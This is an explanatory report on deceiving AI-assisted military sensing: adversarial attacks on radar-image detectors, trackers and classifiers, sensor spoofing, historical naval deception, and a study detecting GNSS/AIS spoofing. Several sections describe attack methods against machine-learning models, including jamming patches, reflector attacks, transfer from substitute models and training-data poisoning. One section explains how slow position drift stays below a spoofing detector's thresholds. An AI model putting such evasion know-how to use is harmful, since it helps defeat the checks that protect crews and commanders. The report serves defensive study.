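# Deceiving AI systems in naval and cyber conflict, and how defenders detect spoofed data and decoys

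## How a false signal travels from a sensor to a decision

Military deception is deliberate action that gives an opponent a false belief, leading them to a decision that helps the deceiver. Navies have long used it to hide real fleets and suggest imaginary ones. In recent years, machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer, has come into use for tasks that deception targets: finding ships in radar images, sorting contacts, and flagging intruders in a computer network. An opponent who feeds such software a false signal may mislead an officer or analyst who never looks at the raw data.

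The target is still the person with the authority to decide. Under US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, planners ask what the opponent will see, think it means and then do. The US Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) treats sensors, intelligence agencies and news media as conduits that carry information to the decision-maker. Some conduits pass an observation on unaltered, while others contain filters, which may change its content, add context or delay it. Every program between a ship's antenna and its captain is a filter in this sense, and a false signal has to get through all of them to deceive the captain.

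### One radar contact, step by step

Suppose a warship's radar picks up a fishing boat fifteen nautical miles away, and an opponent wants the warship to mistake it for a missile boat. The US Navy calls the sequence that follows a kill chain. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides it into 28 functions, from initial detection to assessing damage after an attack. This section simplifies it to six stages. Their order varies between systems, and several usually run at once.

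A radar sensor turns the radio energy it receives into a detection with a range, bearing, strength and time. An opponent can fit a metal reflector to a boat to make its echo larger, or use more elaborate equipment to record the radar's pulse and send back an altered copy. *Maritime Deception and Concealment* (Solomon, 2013) describes how such copies can make a radar register realistic contacts where nothing is present.

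The tracker turns detections into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position, course and speed. It predicts where each tracked object should be on the next sweep and matches new detections to those predictions. A boat making 15 knots covers about 31 metres in a four-second radar rotation, so a stray echo a mile away will not join its track, but one 50 metres away might. A deceiver therefore needs a false contact that keeps appearing and moves as a boat would.

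Trackers are a weaker barrier than this suggests. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested four standard trackers in a driving simulator, where they relied on software that detects objects in camera images. The images were altered to fool only the detector. A score that combines accurate detection with consistent identity fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with one detector, and to 25–27% with a more robust one. A second score, one minus the ratio of errors (missed objects, false objects and swapped identities) to real objects, fell as low as −773%, or nearly nine errors for every real object. In the opening frames, however, false detections were rare and the trackers were almost unaffected. Simulated traffic is a poor guide to the size of the effect at sea, but attackers there should also need to sustain the deception.

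The classifier then assigns a label to the track or radar image, such as "missile boat, 0.83". An opponent can manipulate the label by altering how the contact looks to the sensor, or months earlier by corrupting the classifier's training examples. The label also helps filter out false contacts. When Wu and colleagues applied one fixed disturbance to every frame, one detector labelled the phantoms mostly as birds and the other mostly as chairs. A system that follows only vehicles would often discard both.

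Sensor fusion combines the radar track with other available sources, such as a camera, the boat's own identity broadcast or a report from another ship, into one estimate. A false signal can enter through any of these sources, and the others may contradict it. Published evidence on attacks against fusion is thin. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, drones and ground robots. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tried just 4 against fused sensors. An object that an attacker erases from a laser scan may still be visible on camera, so many of the reported attacks might fail against a complete vehicle. But in one case from the survey, Shen and colleagues defeated fusion by spoofing GPS at the moments when it could override more reliable sensors, steering a vehicle off its road.

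The decision aid turns fused tracks into a ranked list of threats or a recommended action, and it can make a small falsehood worse. In the survey's example, attackers struggle to make a laser scanner register a phantom car closer than five metres, but they can create a moving one at medium range. The targeted car's prediction software can then project the phantom's path into an imminent collision and trigger hard braking. A naval aid that ranks contacts by time to closest approach could similarly treat a false track on a converging course as an urgent threat. An aid can also hide uncertainty that the commander needs to see. If the classifier scores the fishing boat at 0.51 for "missile boat" and 0.49 for "fishing boat", and the screen shows only the winner, the commander can't see how close the scores were.

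The commander reads the screen in light of orders, intelligence reports and expectations, then gives an order or withholds one. False information can also enter at this stage without passing through a sensor, for instance as a planted report that missile boats will be out tonight. If the classifier was fooled, sending a helicopter to look wastes a flight, and firing wastes a missile and perhaps kills a fishing crew. The deceiver gains nothing if nobody acts on the label. When a weapon fires automatically, the human decision came earlier, when someone switched it to automatic.

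### From log to response

Network defense follows a similar chain. Computers and network equipment write logs of logins, programs started and connections opened. Detection software reads the logs and issues alerts, either because an entry matches a known pattern or because a learned model scores it as unusual. Other software groups the alerts into a suspected incident. Then an analyst, or a rule an analyst wrote, blocks an account, disconnects a machine or takes no action.

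An intruder can delete or forge log entries, make hostile traffic resemble ordinary traffic, or set off so many harmless alerts that defenders are slow to reach the important one. Attackers can also corrupt the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first such attacks to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for worms (programs that spread themselves between computers), and to 2008, against spam filters. A radar echo comes from outside the ship, but a computer keeps its own logs. This puts network defenders at a disadvantage, because an intruder who controls the computer may also control the logs.

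### Hiding the real, showing the false

A deceiver can remove true information or supply untrue information. Solomon, a former US Navy surface warfare officer, classes removing information as concealment, which includes restricting radio and radar emissions, sailing under cloud, and filling a radar band with noise. Decoys, false radar contacts and false messages count as deception in the narrower sense. Concealment and deception work best together, because concealment alone can leave a conspicuous gap. A cloud of chaff, the metallic strips that ships launch to confuse radar, hides what is behind it but also draws the opponent's attention to that area.

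A single disturbance can make an AI detector both miss real ships and report false ones. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) showed this in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, using images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed picture. They subtracted a computed pattern from the area around each ship to imitate a jammer that weakens the ship's echo. The share of ships that the detector missed rose from 4% to 41%, and false detections rose from about one in every 23 images to about one per image. The researchers altered only image files, and the jammer that would do this over real water remains a proposal.

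Some deceptions raise the opponent's uncertainty by offering several plausible stories, so that the opponent delays, spreads forces thinly or does nothing. Others lower it by reinforcing what the opponent already believes until the decision maker is, in the U.S. Army's phrase, "especially certain and very wrong". Producing false certainty is harder because the planner has to know the opponent's beliefs and intelligence system well. Army planners recommend creating false certainty in confident risk-takers and confusion in hesitant opponents.

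A commander's response to decoys depends as much on weapons stocks as on temperament. Solomon argues that a commander who must ration missiles for a long war will hesitate when real and false contacts look alike. One who expects a short war may fire at all of them and identify the real ones afterward from the wreckage. The deception then wastes the commander's missiles instead of causing delay, which helps the deceiver if its valuable ships are elsewhere but is disastrous if they are among the contacts.

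### Spoofing, jamming, decoys and ordinary error

Spoofing sends a counterfeit signal that a receiver accepts as real. Jamming drowns the signal in noise without replacing it, so the operator usually knows something is wrong. An operator with two receivers in different places can also locate the jammer. A decoy is an object or emission meant to look like a valuable target. Its echo can be genuine, since a reflector on a raft really is there, but the conclusion that it is a valuable target is false.

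Jamming can also deceive. According to the U.S. Army manual, before three German warships broke out of Brest in February 1942, the Germans jammed British radars at the same time every day until the operators blamed the atmosphere for the interference. On the day of the escape, the operators saw the interference but misinterpreted it.

Ordinary errors can lead to a wrong decision even when no opponent is involved. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the U.S. Navy's own F/A-18F fighters over the Red Sea. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the data link between the strike group's ships and aircraft had been degrading for weeks, and that no one had dealt with repeated failures in the system for telling friend from foe. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner and killed all 290 people aboard, a case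 that Johnson and colleagues use to show how stress and short deadlines affect such decisions.

People also make the opposite mistake and take real information for deception. Early in the Second World War, a lost German aircraft came down in Belgium carrying real plans for attacking Belgium and Holland, and the Belgian authorities decided the papers had been planted.

Deception and error can look identical from a ship's bridge. But a broken identification system keeps failing in the same way until someone repairs it, while an opponent who sees a trick fail will change it. A deceiver also gains if the defender logs an attack as a fault, as the British operators in effect did.

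### What the attacker has to know

NIST sorts attacks on models by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, design and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between these two. For example, the attacker may know the design but not the learned parameters, which are the numbers produced by training. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how badly a system can fail, but the case would also apply to a real opponent who had stolen or captured the software.

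An attacker without access to a model can build a substitute, design an attack against it, and hope the real model makes the same mistakes. Zhang, Qin and Wang used full access to one ship detector to make altered images that lowered its average precision (a score out of 100 for finding ships without reporting false ones) from 97.9 to 37.2. The same images also degraded five other detectors that weren't used to make them. But all six detectors belong to the public YOLO family, and the tests used one public set of ship images. A navy's unpublished model, trained on secret data, would be harder to fool. In their survey of vehicle attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that black-box attacks, which are made without access to the model's internals, are usually weaker.

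Besides knowing the model, the attacker has to know something about the sensor's position. Earlier designs for fooling radar-image classifiers with metal reflectors assumed that the attacker knew the angle from which the radar would look. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, dropped that assumption and still fooled a classifier 69.1% of the time, using four reflectors and full knowledge of the model. They tested in simulation and report that nobody has yet demonstrated such an attack physically.

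### What changes when the lookout is software

Software can label every contact at once, and faster than a person can. A false label therefore reaches the commander sooner, after fewer people have examined the evidence. The effect is strongest with radar imagery, which people find hard to read. The company ICEYE was operating 48 radar satellites in June 2025. Lemeire and colleagues point out that users of radar images probably depend on algorithms to interpret them, which makes the algorithms attractive targets.

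The larger change is that many ships can run copies of one model. Unlike ten lookouts, who differ in eyesight, experience and suspicion, ten installations of one model give the same answer to the same input, so a flaw in one exists in all of them. An attacker who holds a copy can also rehearse in private far more times than would be possible with an enemy lookout. Zhang, Qin and Wang refined their pattern over 3,000 rounds. The same flaw may not fool all ten ships, because each sees a contact from a different angle. At the 69.1% success rate that Lemeire and colleagues report, the model would still have given the right label in about three looks out of ten.

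People also made shared mistakes before software. The radar operators of 1942 had all learned the same wrong explanation for the interference they saw, though the Germans had to jam them daily before they learned it. The deceiver's hardest task, predicting how an officer will respond to false information, is still much the same. A deceiver can use a copied classifier to estimate how often a false label will appear, but can't use it to predict what the officer who reads that label will do.

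## What naval deception achieved before machine learning

Twentieth-century navies deceived enemies who relied on periscopes, radio listening posts, radar and sonar. For each case, the questions are which sensor the deceiver targeted, what the enemy was supposed to believe, what the enemy did, and what the deception cost. The evidence is uneven because wartime cases rest largely on recollections and surviving papers, while the US Navy's Cold War exercises produced counts of ships found and missiles aimed.

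Solomon sorts deception tactics roughly by the kind of evidence they falsify. Visual tactics change how a ship looks. In the Second World War, false funnels on tankers bound for Murmansk made them harder for German bomber crews to pick out, and the Royal Navy altered an obsolescent battleship to look like a newer one and lure bombers away from a Malta convoy. Manoeuvre tactics use misleading routes and decoy groups. Communications tactics often distort the pattern of a fleet's radio traffic, because an enemy can seldom decrypt a given message in time to act on it. Electronic and acoustic tactics reproduce a ship's radar echo, transmissions or propeller noise. The last category, cyber operations, includes planting false material for enemy network spies to collect.

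Two of Solomon's concealment tactics, emission control and dispersion, shaped the Cold War exercises. Emission control means keeping radio, radar and noise to a minimum, and dispersion means spreading ships so widely that no formation stands out. Solomon advises using several deception tactics at once, so that data from all the enemy's sensors fits the same story.

### Dazzle paint and the periscope

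From 1917, Britain and later the United States painted ships in bold geometric patterns known as dazzle. The patterns were meant to make a submarine commander looking through a periscope misjudge a ship's course. A torpedo takes time to arrive, so the commander had to estimate the ship's course and speed to aim ahead of it.

Wartime losses can't show whether dazzle camouflage worked. *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024) gives the number of Allied ships sunk, damaged or captured as 1,523 in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918. But U-boat activity tripled in 1917, and the convoy system began in the middle of that year. After the war, the British found no clear evidence that dazzle had ever confused anyone. The Americans celebrated that only 1% of their dazzled ships had sunk, but they didn't compare them with unpainted ships.

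In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to measure how far camouflage paint misled observers about a ship's heading. Observers looked through a periscope at painted model ships on a moving belt that imitated the sea, and turned a dial to show which way each ship seemed to be heading. Blodgett reported errors of up to about 60 degrees. Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) "Ship camouflage" 105 years on*, reanalysed the data, ran a new control experiment and found that the paint twisted the apparent heading by only about 7 degrees. A further 19 to 23 degrees came from a tendency to see any ship, painted or not, as sailing more nearly parallel to the horizon than it was. The two errors add up on some headings but partly cancel on others, where the paint helps the submarine by reducing the observer's total error.

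Lovell and colleagues had found the same two effects in an online experiment with 16 people. The twist was about 10 degrees for a pattern of circles they had devised. Their simulated torpedo attacks suggest that the distortion would have protected only fast ships, and only against submariners with little horizon bias. That bias shrank with experience, so dazzle may have been most useful against experienced submariners. Paint was also cheap, so even a small effect could have justified using it.

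### False radio traffic before Pearl Harbor

In late 1941 the US Navy could in practice track Japan's aircraft carriers only by listening to their radios. Japan censored its newspapers and kept foreign attachés away from its naval yards, and the Americans lacked the aircraft to search for the carriers. Codebreakers had recovered only about a tenth of the main Japanese naval code, mostly digits and stock phrases. Analysts also studied who called whom and used radio bearings from a station at Cavite in the Philippines. A single bearing gives direction but not distance, so it could not reliably distinguish the bases at Kure and Sasebo, which were nearly 200 miles apart but lay on almost the same line from Cavite.

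Hanyok (2008), in *Catching the Fox Unaware*, reconstructed Japan's plan to conceal its fleet's voyage to Hawaii from captured documents, interviews and messages that the Americans decrypted only after the war. Japan had learned the need for radio silence in the summer of 1941, when one of its carriers transmitted near Formosa and a Japanese radio team overheard the British reporting the carrier's position. For the voyage, crews disabled their transmitters, in some cases by slipping paper between the contacts of the Morse keys. Tokyo broadcast orders repeatedly on several frequencies so that no ship had to acknowledge them.

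The planners feared that sudden silence would give the carriers away, so they sent the ships' regular radio operators ashore to bases in Japan, where they went on transmitting under the carriers' old call signs. American listeners could recognise an operator's "fist", the individual rhythm of his Morse. Other aircraft moved into the empty training bases to keep up the usual radio traffic. On 30 November listeners at Cavite took a bearing that put the flagship Akagi near Sasebo, when the striking force was nearly a thousand miles east of the Kurile Islands.

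The Americans picked up perhaps a dozen false transmissions, which were enough to mislead their analysts because they agreed with what the analysts already believed. Since 1927 US radio intelligence had followed Japanese exercises in which the main fleet waited in home waters for the Americans to come. Admiral Yamamoto had dropped that plan early in 1941, but American intelligence missed the change. When reports of the carriers stopped in December, Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, did not find it unusual, because there had been seven similar gaps in the previous six months. His patrol planes kept searching south and west of Hawaii, but the attack came from the north.

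Joseph Rochefort, who ran the radio intelligence unit in Hawaii, and Edwin Layton, Kimmel's intelligence officer, later denied that false radio traffic could have fooled them. Hanyok answers that they expressed no doubt about any intercept or bearing in their reports before the attack. That is persuasive evidence of what they told Kimmel. It is harder to know how much difference the false messages made, since analysts who expected the carriers to stay at home might have placed them there anyway.

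The deception required few sacrifices from Japan, though the fleet avoided scouting ahead by air because a lost pilot might have radioed for directions. When operators tested their transmitters the day before the attack, they found that rust and paper residue had disabled many of them. The Japanese could check whether the deception was working because they monitored US naval traffic from Hawaii, and a team aboard Akagi listened to Honolulu's commercial stations for any sign of alarm.

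### Carriers as bait at Leyte Gulf

In October 1944, Japan used its carriers as decoys during the American landings at Leyte in the Philippines. Admiral Halsey's fleet stood between the landings and a Japanese force of battleships and cruisers, so the Japanese positioned their carriers to the north for him to find. His scout planes spotted them, and he went after them, leaving the San Bernardino Strait open.

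There were warning signs. *The Queen Sacrifice*, by the US Navy flyers Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch, notes that the scouts reported empty flight decks and few defending fighters. But Halsey had already remarked that the carriers were the one piece missing from the puzzle, and the scouts had now found them. The paper cites Magruder's principle, which holds that it is easier to exploit what an enemy already believes than to change it.

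The battleships came through the strait and met only small escort carriers, destroyers and destroyer escorts. Admiral Kurita, who commanded the battleships, then made a mistake much like Halsey's. He mistook the escort carriers for full-sized ones, focused on them, and wasted the opening the decoys had created. Japan gained almost nothing from the deception, even though it had worked as planned.

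Japan lost all four carriers in the decoy force. That loss was tolerable only because the fleet had lost most of its carrier aircraft in the Battle of the Philippine Sea four months earlier, which left the ships with little other use. Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch want the US Navy to consider using its own carriers as decoys, but a carrier with a working air wing would be a far greater loss.

### False convoys and a diverted missile

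With radar in use, a force could imitate a fleet without putting a real one at risk. On the night of 5–6 June 1944, Allied bombers dropped chaff over the English Channel while flying overlapping circuits that moved toward France at about the speed of a convoy. Below them, small boats towed balloons fitted with radar reflectors. The planners wanted German radar operators to see two invasion fleets, one heading for the coast north of Le Havre and the other for the Boulogne area, both well away from the real landings in Normandy. Allied air attacks had damaged much of the German radar chain but had left some stations working where the false convoys would appear.

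The convoys' effect is hard to establish because German commanders already expected the main landing near Calais, partly because of a much larger deception about armies in England. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks afterward. The main resources used were bombers and crews, who had to rehearse very precise flying.

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, a decoy protected one British ship but led to the loss of another. Two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles, which find their targets with a small radar in the nose, at a group of British ships. The frigate HMS Ambuscade launched chaff as a decoy and escaped. The missiles, which still had fuel and a working radar, then hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor, which was close by, gave a large radar echo and had no chaff launchers. Twelve men died, and the British lost three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters. Their troops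 then crossed much of East Falkland on foot.

### Hiding carriers from Soviet bombers

The US Navy tested emission control, dispersion and decoy groups in two series of exercises between 1956 and 1972. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a 2011 Naval War College article by Angevine, recounts the exercises from declassified reports. When the series began, the Navy expected a carrier in the Mediterranean to survive less than two hours in a nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

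Soviet bombers would search for carriers by radar, and a carrier at the center of a ring of escorts is unmistakable on a radar screen. Jeremiah Denton, a lieutenant who had tested airborne radars, and Ralph Beatty, a civilian analyst, proposed breaking up the ring, an idea Denton called Haystack. The ships would scatter among merchant traffic and switch off their transmitters, and other warships would pose as carriers.

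The first major test, in January 1957, set two carriers against a submarine and land-based aircraft. The carriers operated up to 250 miles apart and launched 30 to 35 simulated atomic strikes a day before anyone "attacked" them. The cruiser Boston and two destroyers sailed close together to look like a carrier group, and "shot down" several aircraft that came to investigate. Old habits caused the failures. Three destroyers started within ten miles of the carrier Coral Sea, and a search plane detected it in the first five minutes.

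In March the destroyers kept their distance. The opposing aircraft made eight strikes and detected thirteen possible targets, but only one strike correctly identified a carrier. Three investigated or attacked Boston's group, and two attacked the fleet's oilers (fuel ships), which were sailing with destroyers as decoys. Aircraft listening for transmissions located the fleet's operating area but could not tell which ship was which. Heavy cloud and squalls also helped the fleet.

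An April exercise in the Aegean went badly. It required night flying, so the carriers switched on TACAN, the radio beacon that guides aircraft home. A listening aircraft picked up the beacon of the carrier Lake Champlain soon after the exercise began, and search planes then followed the ship almost continuously. The cruiser Salem and two destroyers drew search planes after them for several hours, until daybreak showed that the group had no carrier. Echoes from the land hid the attackers from the ships, whereas the Navy had hoped that islands would confuse the attackers' radar.

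The fleet's commander declared the series a success. In the three exercises, every carrier but one lasted at least eight hours, and half lasted more than fifteen. The commander advocated the idea, and American crews played the enemy, so the figures are a rough guide to how Soviet bombers would have performed. Still, a few hours were enough for the carriers to strike the airfields from which more bombers would come.

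### Hiding carriers from submarines

By the 1960s the main threat was a nuclear submarine whose missiles could reach 250 nautical miles, well beyond a carrier group's usual defensive perimeter of 100. It was fast and could stay submerged indefinitely, but it had to find and identify its target, mostly by listening. In its second series, UPTIDE, the Navy tried to corrupt what the submarine heard.

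The first three exercises, in early 1969, used conventional tactics. Over 144 hours, submarines fired 78 simulated missiles at the carrier, and umpires judged that 87% flew in a direction that would have let them find it. The carrier lasted nine hours on average. In the next phase, the ships dispersed, kept quiet and stayed below the speed at which propellers become noisy, while escorts imitated the carrier. Over nearly 650 hours, the submarines fired 56 missiles, fewer than a third of them in a useful direction. The rate of well-aimed missiles fell from about 47 per 100 hours to fewer than three.

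Angevine reports that the carrier's average survival between missile firings rose to almost five and a half days, and calls this an eighteenfold improvement. Compared with the nine-hour average, the increase is closer to fifteenfold. The two phases also used different carriers and mostly different submarines, so the last exercise of the second phase gives a cleaner comparison. In that exercise, the carrier Ticonderoga avoided detection for 140 hours, then returned to conventional tactics, and a submarine targeted it within four and a half hours. This comparison is still imperfect, because the submarines had already spent almost six days in the same waters.

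Artificial noise was among the most effective tools. A minesweeper carried a device called Tergiversator, which played the engine sounds and sonar of a carrier and its escorts into the water. The crew of the submarine Plunger listened to it for three hours, decided it was a heavy warship, and fired two missiles at it. In a later exercise, similar decoys drew nine of the sixteen missiles fired. A force could also come to depend on them. In 1971, one group crossing 900 miles of ocean lost its carrier to a submarine only after three of its five noise-makers had broken down.

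Solomon writes that the Navy repeatedly used emission control against the real Soviet ocean surveillance system, as well as in exercises, and that it could severely limit what Soviet listening sensors contributed. However, emission control does not hide ships from an enemy who comes close enough to see them.

### How the Soviet navy meant to check

Maksim Tokarev, a former Soviet naval officer, described the attackers' side in a 2014 article for the Naval War College. He writes that on at least two occasions the ship at the centre of an American formation was a large oiler or supply ship, while the carrier sailed alone elsewhere. The decoy ship had equipment to enlarge its radar echo and was transmitting a TACAN signal, the same kind of beacon signal that had given away Lake Champlain in 1957.

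The Soviets responded by sending aircrews to find the carrier by eye. Two reconnaissance aircraft would fly in at no more than 200 metres to stay under the fleet's radar. Meanwhile, a squadron of bombers would fly as high as possible and launch several missiles from maximum range, without proper targeting, to draw the defenders' attention. The two aircraft would dash into the middle of the formation, locate the carrier and radio its position to the rest of the force. Each aircraft carried six or seven men, none of whom counted on returning.

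A full strike involved about a hundred aircraft for each carrier, and planners expected to lose half of them whether or not it succeeded. American fighters and missiles would have caused most of those losses. Deception would have accounted only for the loss of the two crews, the missiles fired as a distraction, and the delay before the main force knew where to aim.

In peacetime, a Soviet destroyer or frigate would sail within sight of the carrier and report its position in Morse code, the hardest signal to jam. Radio silence and false radar echoes could not hide the carrier from a ship that close. If war came, the ship's captain was to send a final position report and then fire on the carrier's flight deck. He expected the Americans to sink his ship at once. Tokarev calls these ships the Soviet navy's most reliable source, but writes that its airmen preferred reports from other aircraft.

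Soviet planners had learned from listening to American radio how much fighter crews depended on their controllers, and they planned to show those controllers formations that looked like obvious decoys but were fully armed strikes. A defender who has learned to expect decoys can be slow to react to a real attack. None of these plans was tested in war, and Tokarev relies partly on the memories of retired officers.

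### What a silent fleet gives up

When their ships were not allowed to transmit, the American crews used flags and signal lamps, dropped written messages from helicopters, and relayed short-range radio through aircraft. In the 1971 exercise, messages that mattered to the operation took between 10 and 318 minutes to arrive, and even those with the highest priority took up to an hour. The commander often got useful information from distant ships late or not at all, and those ships often lacked his overall picture of the situation. The aircraft relay also nearly ran out of capacity.

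The remedy was to decide more in advance. Staffs issued routes covering several days in one message, and recipients did not acknowledge orders. Before the 1971 exercise the admiral brought his captains into the planning so they could act on his intentions when they couldn't reach him. Solomon likewise concludes that emission control works in modern fleets only if captains have practised using their own initiative.

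Dispersion also has drawbacks. Escorts that stay away from the carrier cannot screen it against submarines, a risk the Haystack planners accepted where submarines were few. Ships can also be too far apart to help each other once the enemy recognizes the deception, as Solomon says happened to the Japanese at Midway. And a carrier that has to stay slow and keep its beacon off cannot freely do its main job of operating aircraft.

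### Conditions for success

The famous cases are a biased sample because historians rarely write about deceptions that failed early. The exercises are more useful because the Navy recorded its failures as well as its successes.

These deceptions worked despite weak evidence because they fit what the enemy already believed. Before Pearl Harbor, a dozen radio messages were enough to mislead the Americans. At Leyte, Halsey pursued the Japanese decoy carriers even though his scouts reported that their decks were empty.

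Agreement between channels matters as much as their number. In 1941 Japan had to maintain an elaborate deception in only one channel because it had closed the others. The American oiler needed both a large echo and the right beacon, since Soviet aircraft could check one against the other. The real force also has to stay quiet for as long as the false one is operating. In the Aegean exercise, Lake Champlain's beacon ruined the deception while Salem's decoy group was still working.

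Deception works better when the enemy has little time to check, but it depends more on whether they have a different source to check against. The Pearl Harbor deception held for about three weeks because the Americans had no other source. Plunger listened for three hours but heard only more of the same false sound. The aircraft following Salem had been fooled for most of a night, but they only needed enough light to see her to discover the deception.

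## False positions and false identities at sea

International rules require large merchant ships to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and keep it running. AIS is a radio that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while the ship is under way. Other ships can receive the broadcast from 20 to 30 nautical miles away, and satellites can receive it too. The position normally comes from the ship's receiver for GNSS, the family of satellite navigation systems that includes GPS.

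Three kinds of deception can produce the same odd track on a map of ship traffic. Someone outside the ship can deceive its GNSS receiver, so that the ship reports a false position through no action of the crew. The people running a ship can falsify its AIS report while the receiver works correctly. Or someone can broadcast a track for a ship that isn't there, using a real ship's identity or an invented one. Defenders have to tell these apart because the evidence that exposes one is often useless against another. For example, a transmitter that deceives receivers usually affects every ship nearby, but when a tanker falsifies its own report, the reports from ships around it look normal.

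### Why receivers accept counterfeits

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites about 20,000 km away. These signals are very weak when they arrive. Civilian GPS signals also have a public format and contain no proof of who sent them, so a transmitter on a tower or a balloon can imitate several satellites at once at higher power. The receiver locks on to the stronger signals and computes a false position, which the ship's AIS set then broadcasts.

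Ships are easy targets because their navigation equipment is old. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told Scientific American, in *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, that ships' receivers are about 15 years out of date. Some use only GPS, on a single frequency, while an ordinary smartphone can use four satellite systems on two or three frequencies.

Designers developed AIS in the 1990s to prevent collisions, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground. Kessler and Zorri write in *AIS Spoofing* that the system does not check whether a reported position is plausible, when a message was sent or who sent it, and does not protect its contents from alteration. To demonstrate this, they displayed about a dozen ships off the Florida coast on a chart program. Two were replays of ships that had been there three years earlier, and nothing on the screen distinguished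 them from the real ones.

### Searching the world's traffic for deceived receivers

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, made the first worldwide measurement of GPS spoofing at sea, using AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their method assumes that a spoofer strong enough to cover an area will shift the reported positions of many unrelated ships at once and make those ships appear to move in ways no ship can.

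The method starts with each ship alone. Much as a radar tracker does, a standard calculation called a Kalman filter predicts the ship's next position, assuming that it holds its course and speed for a few minutes:

predicted position = estimated position + estimated velocity × time elapsed

The method then measures the distance between the predicted position and the next one reported. It flags the report if that distance exceeds 5 km, if the ship's speed exceeds 60 knots, or if the ship appears to be on land. After a gap of more than seven minutes, the filter restarts because its prediction would be too uncertain. The researchers based the 5 km limit on their data: after they removed reports on land or at impossible speeds, only 0.3% of the rest were more than 5 km from their predicted positions.

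A container ship that makes 15 knots and reports every three minutes covers about 1.4 km between reports. If its next report puts it 8 km from the last one, that position is 6.6 to 9.4 km from the predicted one, depending on the direction of the jump, and the method flags it. The implied speed of about 86 knots is also impossible. If a spoofer instead shifts the position sideways by a further 200 metres with each report, every report falls well inside the limit. The filter treats the drift as a small change of course and adjusts its next prediction to match. After two hours, the reported position is 8 km from the ship's true position, and the method has not flagged any of the reports.

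The method records an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window are anomalous, which filters out brief glitches. The episode ends only after two hours without an anomaly.

The last step compares anomalies across ships. For each episode, the method draws a line from the ship's last normal position to its first normal position afterwards. It then searches for groups of at least five crossings between different ships' lines within about 50 km, roughly the reach of a transmitter on the coast. It discards ships whose anomalies never coincide with another ship's, since a faulty radio or a dishonest owner could explain those.

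Raymaker and colleagues found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, fewer than 1% of the vessels they examined. Half the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. The episodes formed 31 hotspots, and the researchers judge that at least 22 show strong evidence of spoofing. Independent reports supported 13 of the 22, in the Black Sea, the Red Sea, the waters off Gaza, the Gulf near Hormuz and East Asia. The other nine of the 22 were new, including zones in the Baltic, the Gulf of Mexico and the Canary Islands. The remaining nine of the 31 hotspots, mostly on rivers in China and Russia, had weaker signatures.

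Some false tracks were also easier for a crew to spot than others. In 11 zones ships seemed to sail in circles, and dozens of ships off Gaza appeared to be at an airport in Jordan. Any navigator would recognize these positions as false. In 14 zones, however, the false positions lay along straight lines, which look much more like an ordinary voyage.

### The Red Sea pattern before the grounding

In May 2025 the 75,000-ton container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea and stayed there for more than five weeks. Investigators of shipping incidents have attributed the accident to spoofing. Before the grounding, the ship's AIS track jumped onto a straight line that the ship wasn't following.

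Raymaker and colleagues found the same kind of line near Port Sudan in their January data. On 21 January the reported position of the bulk carrier Charmous jumped onto one, and at least 11 other ships nearby showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The latitude of the false track matched that of MSC Antonia's false track to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre, which is strong evidence that one source, or one configuration of equipment, produced both. The paper gives the interval between the two incidents as five months, though January to May is nearer four.

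The researchers made this match in hindsight. They argue that a live version of their system could have warned ships away, which seems right for this zone because the pattern was already visible. They make a similar claim about Hormuz, where they found sustained interference more than a year before the 2026 war. That finding is less impressive as a forecast, because interference in the region was already well known and the paper's own coordinates put the zone's centre near Abu Dhabi, well inside the Gulf. The researchers also didn't test how many of their 31 zones would have produced warnings that weren't followed by an incident.

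### What the method misses

By design, the search misses displacements below 5 km, episodes shorter than half an hour, intermittent interference, and anything that affects only one ship. It may also stop detecting a false position that jumps once and then moves like a real ship, because the filter should gradually accept the new track as normal.

A detection method that requires several ships to show the same anomaly would discard an attack on a single ship as a fault, and this gap matters most in a conflict. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* quotes Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, on past accusations that Iran manipulated GNSS to draw particular ships into its waters and seize them.

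The method's rates of false alarms and misses are unknown because nobody has a list of true spoofing incidents to check it against. Raymaker and colleagues did test how much their results depended on their settings. They recovered all 31 zones with any deviation threshold from 2 to 10 km, but only 17 when they required 90% of reports in a window to be anomalous instead of 70%. They also checked 22 busy ports where they knew of no spoofing, and the method flagged fewer than 1% of ships in each. That is reassuring, though Hong Kong is an odd choice for one of these ports because one of the 31 zones is centred close by.

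Some of the new zones are more doubtful than the overall grade suggests. The one off Norway had an irregular shape and a single short burst of activity, which seems to be weaker evidence by the paper's own criteria. In the Gulf of Mexico, almost 200 ships jumped straight north or south, or straight east or west, on 31 December, some by thousands of kilometres. The researchers consider spoofing the most likely cause, though a data fault that corrupted only the latitude or only the longitude could produce the same cross shape. But a separate US government feed shows the same event, so a fault in one company's processing can't be the whole explanation.

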